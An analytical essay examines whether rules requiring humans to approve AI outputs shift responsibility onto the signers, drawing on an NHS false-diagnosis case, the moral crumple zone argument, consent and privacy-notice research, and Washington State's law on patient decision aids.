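# Whether mandated human sign-off on AI outputs shifts responsibility onto users

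## What a sign-off rule is and what the dispute is about

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence require a person to approve its outputs before they take effect. For example, a doctor may have to approve a suggested diagnosis, or a lawyer a drafted court filing. This required approval is a sign-off. The person who gives it is the signer, and the person the decision is about is the affected person. A patient who signs a consent form is both. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend sign-off, according to a BMJ (2026) critique of the "clinician in the loop". Defenders say that sign-off keeps a human in control. Critics say that it often leaves control with whoever built and configured the system, and makes the signer answer for the errors.

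*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes one sign-off that went wrong. A healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. Annie's summary from around that time left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and doses of drugs he was not taking. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

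A human reviewer must approve every such summary before it enters the record. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), the reviewer spotted the mistake and worked on a corrected version, then got distracted and saved the original. The patient received an invitation to an eye screening for diabetics. A nurse later questioned the diagnosis at an unrelated blood test. Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not respond to questions.

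Control is the signer's actual ability to detect a bad output and change the result. The reviewer had control over this one document but presumably had no say in how often the tool invented a medical history, and someone who corrects 99 of every 100 false summaries still files one. Accountability, by contrast, means having to explain a decision and face sanctions for it. Noble's explanation went no further than the reviewer's mistake. Nolan reports no sanctions against anyone, but the case shows how an account of an error can end at the signer when the error began elsewhere.

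### Approving, watching and working together

People call many different arrangements "human in the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify them using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the human acts as the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches differ in their possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count, because halting produces no output.

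If the machine makes no real queries to the human, the human is doing "trivial monitoring". The output depends on the machine alone (formally, it is a total function), and the human can only let it through or stop it. In "endpoint action", the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer becomes the output. This is a many-one reduction to the human. In "involved interaction", a Turing reduction, the machine makes more than one real query, perhaps with no fixed limit. Their example is a route planner in a car. A driver who can only accept or reject one route is doing trivial monitoring, while choosing from several routes is endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver and the planner would work out together when to leave, what kind of route to take and how many stops to make.

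Sign-off can fall into two of these categories. A button that only lets the user approve or refuse an output is trivial monitoring. Annie's reviewer was acting at the endpoint, because they could rewrite the summary. Joint work with a system, such as a long exchange with a chatbot, counts as involved interaction.

Continuous monitoring should also be distinguished from sign-off, although both fall into the same category in the formalism. Chiodo and colleagues' example of monitoring is the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She could brake or take the wheel, but the car first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact. In practice, a monitored machine keeps going unless the person acts, while a system that requires sign-off does nothing until the person acts. This probably makes sign-off the stronger safeguard, unless the signer has started rubber-stamping,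 or approving outputs without examining them.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where it is possible, but they claim that it has an unavoidable drawback. Each real query is a question that a human can understand, so a long exchange breaks one black box into several smaller ones and makes the result easier to explain. But the exchange also mixes the human's contributions with the machine's, until nobody can tell which decision caused a failure. With a single approval at the end, the system stays opaque but the human's part is clear.

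"Unavoidable" may be too strong. The claim rests on reasoning about the structure of the set-ups, without measurements of how courts or investigators fare with each. Logs could conceivably be good enough to rerun an exchange with one answer changed, though Chiodo and colleagues doubt that records would settle it. The half of the claim that concerns sign-off is harder to dispute, because a signature is easy to find but doesn't show whether it made any difference to the result.

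### What it would mean for responsibility to shift

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and a sign-off rule affects each differently. Annie's output and the reviewer's keystroke were both causally responsible for the false entry, which would not exist if either were removed. The reviewer also had a role responsibility before anything went wrong, because the practice had given them the job of checking. Moral responsibility concerns whether blame is fair, which depends on what the reviewer knew, could foresee and was free to do. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns who must pay damages or face a penalty, and legal rules may ignore part of what matters morally.

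A sign-off rule creates a role and makes the signer a cause of whatever takes effect. Neither fact establishes blame or liability, though people easily assume it does ("she signed it, so it's her fault"). *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 article on medical responsibility, warns regulators not to allocate responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway.

One party can become responsible for an error without making another less responsible. If a company sells a faulty tool and a hospital skips its own tests, the hospital's negligence does not reduce the company's. Compensation is a partial exception, since a victim normally recovers a loss only once, and what one party pays, another does not have to. "Shift" can therefore mean two things. In the weak sense, the signer now answers for errors alongside everyone who answered before. In the strong sense, the signer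 answers and someone else is let off, in law or in practice. Evidence that signers get blamed supports only the weak sense. Establishing the strong sense would require knowing what would have happened to the developer or the employer if nobody had signed.

People who complain about sign-off usually mean it in the strong sense. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in negligence claims, warned UK ministers that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). It proposes treating AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which could make developers easier to sue. The society has an interest in protecting its members, and its warning is a forecast that isn't based on a count of court judgments. A proposal in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers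 answerable for validating updates and documenting limits, hospitals for local testing and training, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the individual patient.

### The moral crumple zone

The critics' best-known argument comes from Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone," who protects the technology by taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

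One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed data, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The angle grew so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which resumed whenever a pilot lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed instrument feedback and training among the causes, along with the crew's responses. American news coverage led with the pilots and mentioned only in the second half of the story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors,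 though not yet on this plane.

Her explanation covers regulation as well as unfair headlines. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it is automated. So when a crash results from the interaction between crew and machine, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

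Elish says she studied perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and left legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses. Plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its maker, and largely spared the technicians. So crumple zones form in some accidents and not in others, and a handful of chosen cases cannot show how often they form.

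The pilots of Flight 447 took over a failing aircraft in the middle of an emergency, so they were not approving anything either. A signer, by contrast, receives a finished output, and the decision waits, at least on paper, until the signer has looked at it. The point about certification still applies to sign-off. As in Noble's account of Annie, if a tool is acceptable on condition that a human checks every output, then any error that gets through is, almost by definition, a failure to check.

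### The case for requiring a signature

A signer often knows things that the system does not. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a tool for reading prostate scans whose assessments radiologists confirm, modify or reject, using patient information that the algorithm never receives. But a signer may not use that knowledge. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that an AI scribe, software that drafts consultation notes, dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which left a patient in England with a report of nerve damage. Clinicians sign off such notes, but Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog that collected this and similar errors, found that patients were often the ones who noticed them.

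Test results challenge the argument from context more directly. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform doctors with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tests, but notes that such tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice. That caveat is important because a test question usually includes the relevant facts, which makes a reviewer's outside knowledge least useful there.

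The argument from answerability would hold even if reviewers did not improve accuracy. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that patients should be able to find out who answers for a consequential decision, ask that person to reconsider, hear the reasons and obtain a correction. Software cannot face sanctions, so Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans to account. The clinical AI article also warns that a nominal checkpoint can leave the algorithm's influence largely unchanged, in which case the patient gets little beyond the name of the person responsible.

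Sign-off also slows the use of AI, which can be good. Checking each output takes staff time, so an organisation cannot expand its use of a barely tested tool faster than it can find people to check the outputs. But sign-off can fail to slow adoption, and Ben Green argues in his review of oversight policies that the promise of human review helps flawed systems get adopted in the first place.

### When a signer can really review

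The outcome then depends on the conditions of the review. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen named four in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. Authority and ability are easy to confuse. A clerk whose screen has a "reject" button, but whose manager counts rejections against her, has the ability to intervene but lacks the authority to challenge the system.

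Time is probably the condition that is most visibly unmet. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that "rushed" health care leaves little room for careful oversight, least of all in poorly funded settings. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026) goes further, arguing that the constraints on clinicians prevent them from questioning outputs in any meaningful way. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "cognitive space" instead of the time that Duke Health lists. That seems closer to what Annie's reviewer lacked, because the reviewer had found the error but then lost their train of thought.

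More time would not fix automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, also describes confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their own first assessment and dismiss it when it does not. Automation bias is the bigger problem for sign-off because it can lead a signer to abandon a correct judgment. It may also get worse with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which tools that give direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. The essay gives no effect sizes. If the finding holds, a signer who meets all four conditions in the first month may no longer meet them after a year.

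Critics add a further condition, that the signer be able to contest the framing as well as the output. To contest something is to challenge it in a way that can change the result. The framing is what has been settled before the signer sees anything, such as the question asked, the options shown, the quantity predicted and the threshold used. Suppose a hospital tool flags every patient whose predicted risk of readmission is above 20 per cent, and a nurse must approve each flag. She may understand the tool, have an hour per case and be free to override it (decide against its output). But she can contest only the output. She never sees the patients at 19 per cent, and she cannot object that readmission is a poor measure of need, since patients who cannot get to the hospital are never readmitted. Abulibdeh makes a related argument that oversight modelled on a single neutral reviewer fails to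 detect harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

This is a demanding condition, because similar patients would get different treatment if every signer could move the threshold. Van de Sande and colleagues' framework also covers everything from procurement to decommissioning, so someone could contest the framing before the hospital buys the tool. A workable version might require only that signers can reach somebody who can change the framing, and that the objections they raise with that person sometimes succeed.

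Any sign-off, whether on a consent form or a court filing, raises three questions: what the signer could see and change, whether the signer could contest the framing, and who bore the consequences when the output was wrong. With the false diabetes entry, the reviewer could see and correct the summary, but nothing in Nolan's account suggests that the reviewer had any say over how the tool worked. The patient bore most of the consequences, and the official explanation attributed the error to the reviewer.

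## Signed consent forms and privacy notices

Medicine and privacy law relied on signatures and clicks long before anyone had to approve an AI output. Critics in both fields have complained for decades that people sign without understanding, and that the signature then helps whoever asked for it. These cases are simpler than that of a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis of a patient, because the person who signs is also the person affected.

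### What consent requires and what a form proves

Informed consent requires the doctor to disclose the relevant facts and the patient to understand them, agree voluntarily and have the mental capacity to decide. According to *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, by Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, American doctors are supposed to explain a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives in language a middle-school pupil could follow, and to invite questions. In ordinary care the doctor then notes the conversation in the patient's record. Before surgery, both often sign a form several pages long, with standard wording set by hospital committees. So the patient can refuse the operation but has little say over the form or which alternatives the doctor brings up.

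The signature is evidence of consent and not the consent itself. A patient who signed can still claim that the doctor left out an important risk, and agreeing to an operation does not excuse a careless one. What generally does pass to the patient is the risk of a complication that the doctor disclosed and that occurs without negligence. (Washington State gives extra weight to a signed acknowledgement that doctor and patient used a decision aid.)

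In contract law, a signature can have a stronger effect. American courts may refuse to enforce an intolerable term, but they also look for a flaw in how the parties made the contract, such as a term the customer never saw. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, point out that a company with a signed disclosure form can show that the term was not hidden. The customer then loses the argument, however bad the term is. The signature shifts responsibility in the strong sense because it defeats a claim the company might otherwise have lost.

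### The case against relying on consent

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that people consent to a description of an action, much as they believe a statement, and that consent to one description does not extend to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks they were right, even though organs consist of tissue. Likewise, someone who agrees to a treatment without knowing that it causes a side effect has not agreed to the side effect, even if every doctor knows about it.

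A longer form won't solve this, because a procedure can always be described in more detail, and eventually there is more than a reader can take in. O'Neill grants that long lists of specific propositions reassure administrators, because they protect against litigation. Her argument applies to sign-off too. A reviewer who approves a diabetes code in a patient's record has approved the code, but may not have thought about the eye screening invitation that follows from it.

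Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a broader and more empirical argument. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding, that require one party to give another standard information before a decision. Such a rule works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, the disclosing party presents them properly, and the recipient reads, understands and uses them. They argue that these conditions are rarely all met.

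Their evidence on patients comes from other people's studies. Clarence Braddock and colleagues examined discussions between doctors and patients for seven elements, including alternatives, uncertainties and a check on the patient's understanding. Only 9 per cent of decisions met the criteria for completeness, so many patients never received the information. Mark Hall and colleagues made an unusual effort to explain to patients how their health plans paid doctors. They mailed the information, then telephoned to repeat the main points and ask simple quiz questions. The patients' knowledge rose a lot, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in a large study of breast cancer patients that fewer than half understood the survival rates and fewer than a fifth understood the recurrence rates, although the patients considered both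 important.

Poor recall doesn't always mean poor understanding, since a person can understand a risk, make a decision and then forget the number. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite tests given immediately after intensive teaching, in which patients commonly answered only a third to a half of simple questions. Forgetting probably can't explain all of those low scores.

They conclude that mandated disclosure places "choice, and thus risk and responsibility" on people badly equipped to decide. It may also discourage lawmakers from trying anything better, because they can regard the problem as solved. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work, though they concede some of these themselves. For example, Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and the grades appear to have changed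 where people eat and how clean the kitchens are. These grades are single letters, which are much easier to understand than a cancer prognosis.

The law professor Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the usual legal approach to personal data, which gives people information and choices and leaves them to look after their own interests. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2012) argues that the resulting consent is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic rules would deny people's freedom even more directly. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he writes that American law mostly treats people as consenting if they keep using a service and don't opt out. European law usually requires an affirmative act, such as ticking a box, which is better evidence of agreement but produces so many requests that people stop considering each one. He also cites an analysis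 of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally, so people who accept those terms also agree to whatever the company decides later.

Solove would keep consent but give it less legal effect. A click would give a company only weak permission to use data, and the company would still owe a duty of loyalty and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, whatever the user accepted. A comparable rule for sign-off would treat an approval as weak evidence that somebody had checked the output and leave the provider's and the employer's duties in place.

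### Reading, comprehension, evaluation, action

*Consent All the Way Down*, a Stanford Law School commentary on medical AI, describes four successive steps at which privacy notices fail. People cannot read all the notices, cannot understand the ones they read, and cannot evaluate the risk, and they cannot act on their evaluation because the terms are take-it-or-leave-it. A professional who reviews AI outputs also has to read, understand, evaluate and act, but is in a rather different position.

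University of Michigan School of Information's *Nobody reads privacy policies* reports a 2008 estimate that a typical American internet user would have needed 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of all the sites they visited. That is about 30 working days of unpaid reading. A reviewer is paid to read, and an employer who wants more reading done can hire more reviewers. But reviewers need to read the source as well as the output. Annie's summary for the Londoner left out his tonsillitis, and nobody could have noticed this by reading the summary alone. An employer who allows time to read only the output puts the reviewer in much the same position as the website visitor.

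The professional has a clearer advantage in comprehension. According to the commentary, nearly half of American adults don't read well enough to understand privacy policies. A GP knows what angina is, but may not know how the tool arrived at it. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) quotes an account of algorithms so opaque that even their programmers don't know which factors decided a result. This opacity hardly matters for checking a summary against a hospital letter, but it matters a great deal for contesting the framing, because a nurse cannot object that a risk score measures the wrong thing unless somebody has told her what it measures.

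Whether a reviewer can evaluate an output depends on the type of output. She can compare a summary with the original, but when she reviews a forecast that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, the outcome isn't known yet. She can estimate the risk herself from the patient's history, but if her estimate differs from the forecast, she can't tell which is right. This is closer to the position of the website visitor, who must guess what a company might do with personal data years from now. Experiments on doctors' error detection show that automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has good evidence.

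Cohen puts the word "overrule" in quotation marks because hospitals can make it much easier or harder to do. One hospital might present the AI's recommendation as mere information. Another might make the doctor record a reason for departing from it, consult a colleague or appear before a committee. An insurer might pay only for the treatment the system recommended. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, give automated sepsis warnings built into the medical record as an example of a tool that neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of.

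Most website visitors don't read privacy notices, so they rarely get as far as evaluating them or acting on them. Professionals who sign off on AI outputs usually do read the outputs, but have trouble evaluating them and acting on their conclusions, both of which depend a lot on the employer. Research on privacy notices therefore can't show that sign-off fails, but it does suggest which steps to examine.

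### Whether to tell patients about the AI

Cohen describes a hypothetical man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over active surveillance. She explains the risks, including incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but does not mention that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his health record. On Cohen's reading of American law, she would generally not be liable for failing to tell him. There may be exceptions, for instance if the patient asks, if the AI had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital used it to cut costs. The law professor Sara Gerke took a similar view five years later in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she noted that there is little case law. So the patient may sign a form that describes the surgery accurately without learning that AI influenced his doctor's recommendation.

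Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reports that in recent surveys 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63 per cent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about its use. The page announces an article in the medical journal JAMA in which Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu propose a way to decide which tools patients should be told about. They oppose disclosing every tool. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises their view that doing so would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

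Their proposal uses two factors, the risk that a tool causes physical harm and the patient's ability to act on the information. If both are high, the hospital should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should notify the patient, and if both are low, it doesn't need to do either. Risk here means the risk that remains after human review, so a dangerous tool can count as low-risk if a reviewer is likely to catch its errors, and a sign-off rule can then become a reason not to tell the patient.

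*Consent All the Way Down* calls Mello, Char and Xu's reasoning circular. They rely on the reviewer to reduce the risk, then acknowledge that limited capacity, automation bias and unfamiliarity with a tool's weaknesses may undercut the review. The commentary concludes that some tools in the "neither" category therefore don't belong there, and that the proposal offers no way to identify them.

Calling the proposal circular seems too harsh, because one can ask how likely a reviewer is to catch errors, as Mello, Char and Xu do, without assuming that reviewers catch most of them. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 notes. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, 2 errors reach patients, and if they catch 40 per cent, 12 do. A hospital that knew its reviewers' catch rate could apply the proposal.

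Few hospitals are likely to know how reliable their reviewers are, and the commentary is more convincing on this point. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and adds that a hospital without good data will tend to choose the category that requires no action. If the hospital has overestimated its reviewers, the patient gets neither a reliable check nor a warning, and the reviewer is the obvious person to blame.

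The two sides also disagree about what patients can do with a notice. Mello, Char and Xu describe a daughter who learns that an AI wrote the nursing summary about her mother, checks it for errors and alerts the next nurse. The commentary objects that the three describe patients elsewhere as overloaded with information, and that the daughter would need medical literacy and time. But some errors take no medical training to spot. The Londoner, for example, could have told anyone that he didn't have diabetes. The objection is stronger for errors a family couldn't recognise, such as a misread scan. It is also uncomfortable for a notice to rely on relatives to do the hospital's checking.

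The commentary accepts that disclosure also has drawbacks. Patients in one line of research found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' messages, but rated them lower once they knew AI was involved. If a tool improves care, some patients who hear about it may refuse it and do worse. The commentary answers that this evidence comes from a few uses, such as messaging and mammography, and can't justify silence about every tool in the "neither" category. It also concedes that its own case has a gap, since hardly anyone has measured how many AI tools a hospital stay involves, whether patients understand disclosures about them, or how often patients opt out when they can.

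Spector-Bagdady and London want hospitals to establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before anyone discusses consent, because patients cannot assess or fix a poorly tested tool. In their view, consent then makes sense for real choices, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before seeing a therapist. But a doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty should not use it, even if the patient consents. This seems right, and the same reasoning should apply to a professional's signature.

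### What consent protects

O'Neill criticises consent procedures to defend a more modest version of them. In her view, consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. For this, the patient needs a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more and, where possible, the freedom to withdraw, but doesn't have to absorb everything. Patients can stop chemotherapy or leave a clinical trial, for example, but can't undo the removal of an appendix. A patient who knows that more detail is available and decides without it has judged that they know enough.

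The patient then has something close to a veto, which works even when understanding is poor. A woman who misremembers her recurrence rate and refuses an operation has still stopped the surgeon. So the studies of recall are strong evidence against the claim that consent leads to well-informed choices, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it protects people from force. They still raise some concern about deception, since a person who understands little is easier to mislead. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* agrees with O'Neill's criticisms but finds her solution inadequate. O'Neill also says that consent means little from people who cannot easily refuse, such as prisoners and soldiers.

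Privacy consent falls well short of her standard. Refusing often means going without the service, and the company may change the terms after the user has agreed.

### Signing for someone else

The defence of consent does not apply to professional sign-off. Patients have authority over their own bodies however well they estimate risks, so even a mistaken refusal deserves respect, whereas reviewers have authority over someone else's diagnosis only because they are supposed to improve it. Evidence that reviewers miss errors therefore weakens the case for sign-off much more than evidence of patients' poor recall weakens the case for consent.

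One argument in favour of sign-off is that reviewers are trained and paid. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that people facing an unfamiliar choice usually want advice more than data. *Consent All the Way Down* likewise calls for someone competent to evaluate the tools on the patient's behalf. In theory, a trained professional who checks AI outputs all day is the kind of person these critics of consent want. It is also fairer to hold such a person to a standard of care than a frightened patient to the small print, provided the job allows enough time and freedom to meet that standard.

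Paying the reviewer also gives the employer power over them. Solove notes that European data protection law rarely accepts an employee's consent to an employer's use of their data, because the two are so unequal. Sign-off rules often depend on approval from an employee in the same position, and the employer may well prefer approval, since every rejection takes time.

Lastly, the two signatures affect rights differently. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, describe consent as a controlled and specific way of waiving rights and obligations. A patient who agrees to surgery waives the right not to be cut, for that operation. A doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis can't waive the patient's rights, and the approval doesn't mean that the patient accepted the risk of a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor is responsible for the error, it must be because the doctor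 owed the patient a proper check and was able to carry one out.

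## Patient decision aids under Washington State law

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out treatment options and their outcomes so that a patient can choose between them. Its supporters see it as a remedy for consent forms that patients sign without understanding. In Washington State, a patient who has used an approved aid can sign a statement confirming this, which makes a later lawsuit over consent harder to win. There is good evidence that decision aids leave patients better informed, so the Washington law is a way to test whether a signature can shift responsibility even when the person signing has had real help.

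### What an aid contains

Sawicki's *Patient Protection and Decision-Aid Quality* describes decision aids as simply written, often with diagrams, and with room for notes and questions. Patients go through them at their own pace. An ordinary consent form gives only facts, while an aid also helps patients work out what matters to them. A man with prostate cancer who wants to live as long as possible may choose differently from one who most wants to avoid incontinence.

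The aid prepares the patient for shared decision making, in which the doctor explains the options and the evidence, the patient says which side effects would be hard to live with, and the two agree on a plan. Shared decision making only makes sense if there is more than one reasonable option. At the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Washington State Shared Decision Making Workshop* (2024), Ginny Weir of the Foundation for Health Care Quality said the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, was a suitable subject for it and setting a broken bone was not.

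Washington State promoted the aids both to improve patients' decisions and to reduce costs. In the early 2000s the researcher Jack Wennberg told the state's leaders that medical practice varied so much by region that whether patients got a treatment could depend on where they lived. The legislature's stated purpose, in Justia's *2020 Revised Code of Washington* (2020), was more "genuinely informed, preference-based treatment decisions". The Health Care Authority, the state agency that buys care for Medicaid patients, also hoped to "reduce avoidable costs", according to its *Patient Decision Aid Certification Process*. These aims are often compatible, because some well-informed patients decline surgery. But the aim of reducing costs gives the agency, which also approves the aids, a financial interest in what patients choose.

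### What the patient signs

Washington's law on consent forms predates its provisions on patient decision aids. Justia's *2005 Washington Revised Code RCW 7.70.060* (2005) covers only the ordinary consent form. In 2007, legislators added a second document, the acknowledgement of shared decision making, and Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060* now provides for both.

The ordinary consent form must describe the treatment, its expected results, the recognised alternatives, and the serious risks and benefits of each, including no treatment, in language the patient could reasonably be expected to understand. A patient may instead sign a statement that she chooses not to hear any of this. A signed form is prima facie evidence of informed consent, so it is sufficient proof unless the patient shows by a preponderance of the evidence that she did not give informed consent, meaning that she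 probably did not.

The acknowledgement is prima facie evidence too, but the patient can rebut it only with "clear and convincing evidence". Courts commonly take this to mean that a fact is highly probable, and they attach no percentage to it. The document must include:

- a statement that patient and provider have engaged in shared decision making as an alternative way of meeting the consent requirements;
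- a brief description of the services they have agreed on;
- a brief description of the aid or aids they used for information, for clarifying the patient's values and for guidance in deliberating;
- a statement that the patient understands the seriousness of the condition, the available alternatives, including no treatment, and the risks, benefits and uncertainties of those alternatives;
- a statement that the patient could ask questions, got answers to her satisfaction and intends to receive the services.

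In the last two items, the patient states what she understood and whether the answers satisfied her. The statute does not require anyone to test her understanding, for example by asking her to explain the risks back to the doctor. If she later says she didn't understand, the main evidence against her will be the statement she signed.

The ordinary form has to set out the risks, while the acknowledgement only has to describe the aid. Anyone who wants to know what the patient read about the risks therefore needs the aid as well as the acknowledgement.

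### One operation and two signatures

Suppose Ruth, who is 66 and has arthritis, has a knee replaced. The surgeon operates competently, but she is left with lasting pain. She sues, saying nobody told her this could happen. The surgeon says he did. His note reads "risks discussed", but Ruth's daughter, who came to the appointment, remembers no mention of lasting pain. The jurors think there is a 65 per cent chance that Ruth is right.

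If Ruth signed the ordinary form, 65 per cent is enough to rebut it, and she can try to prove the rest of her case, including that the operation caused the pain. If she signed the acknowledgement, she needs "clear and convincing" evidence. If we take that as roughly 75 per cent, she falls short, and the court treats her as having given informed consent. Ruth then bears the loss, even though the surgeon said and did the same things in both versions.

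The acknowledgement raises the standard of proof that Ruth has to meet. The ordinary form gives the surgeon useful evidence but leaves the standard at a preponderance of the evidence, which is what anyone who sues normally has to meet.

The comparison can include the aid, because the jurors would hear about it. If Ruth watched a video that clearly described lasting pain, she probably knew about that risk, and the video might lower the jurors' estimate from 65 per cent to 20. She would then lose under either standard. A defender of the law could object that it seems fair to make her case harder to win if she watched the video, but the higher standard changes the result only where the evidence still favours the patient after the jurors have taken the aid into account. In those cases, the jurors think the patient probably did not give informed consent.

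A better defence is that jurors may feel sorry for an injured patient and overestimate how likely she is to be right, which a higher standard of proof would partly correct. Another is that the protection may persuade more doctors to use aids, helping many patients while leaving a few worse off. NASHP (2022), a state health policy organisation, suggests that reducing providers' legal risk may ease their hesitation. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many doctors the law has persuaded.

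The aid could occasionally help Ruth. Its text is fixed, so if it omits lasting pain, she can show that to the jurors, which is better evidence than two people's memories of a conversation. The surgeon could still reply that he covered the subject himself and that she signed a statement that he had answered her questions.

### No penalty for leaving the aid out

Under the same statute, a patient cannot cite a doctor's failure to use a form or engage in shared decision making as evidence that the doctor failed to obtain informed consent. The doctor is also not liable for choosing one document over the other. If Ruth's surgeon had an approved knee aid and never offered it to her, she could still argue that he didn't warn her about lasting pain, but she could not cite his failure to offer the aid as evidence.

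This rule makes some sense, because many treatments have no approved aid, and if skipping one counted against doctors, they might send every patient a link just to collect the signature. But the resulting arrangement is lopsided. The legislature rewarded doctors who use an aid with a stronger defence, but it gave patients no right to receive one and nothing if they don't.

### What certification covers

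To qualify as a patient decision aid under Washington law, a tool must present the condition and the options in a balanced way and have outside approval. The approval can come from a national certifying organisation that the Health Care Authority's medical director recognises, or from an evaluation in the United States or Canada against the International Patient Decision Aid Standards. If no current evaluation exists, the medical director can assess and certify the aid directly.

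Washington is the only state that certifies patient decision aids, and the Washington State Health Care Authority has accepted applications since 2016. Under the agency's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, a developer submits the aid and pays $3,000, unless the aid will be free to the public. The medical director may ask specialists to check the evidence, an advisory panel reviews the application, and the director makes a final decision. Certification lasts five years, up from two in the agency's 2016 plan. Developers must report new information that might materially change the aid's content.

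Developers may not say or imply that certification means an aid is of high quality, probably to prevent misleading advertisements. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Engaging health consumers through shared decision making (SDM)* (2022) is less careful, describing the 2012 law as giving the agency authority to certify "high-quality" aids. A certificate that a company may not present as a mark of quality is still enough to raise the standard of proof against a patient.

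Most certified aids carry a fee, and some are available only through a provider or health system, according to the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)*. A year after an operation, a patient who is thinking of suing the hospital may have to ask it for the decision aid video to check what she was told.

### How often doctors have used the protection

The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Shared decision making workshop slides* (2024) list 44 certified aids: 24 on end-of-life care, 7 on joint replacement and the spine, 5 on maternity, 5 on the heart and 3 on cancer screening. There seems to be no public count of signed acknowledgements, or of lawsuits in which the higher standard decided the outcome.

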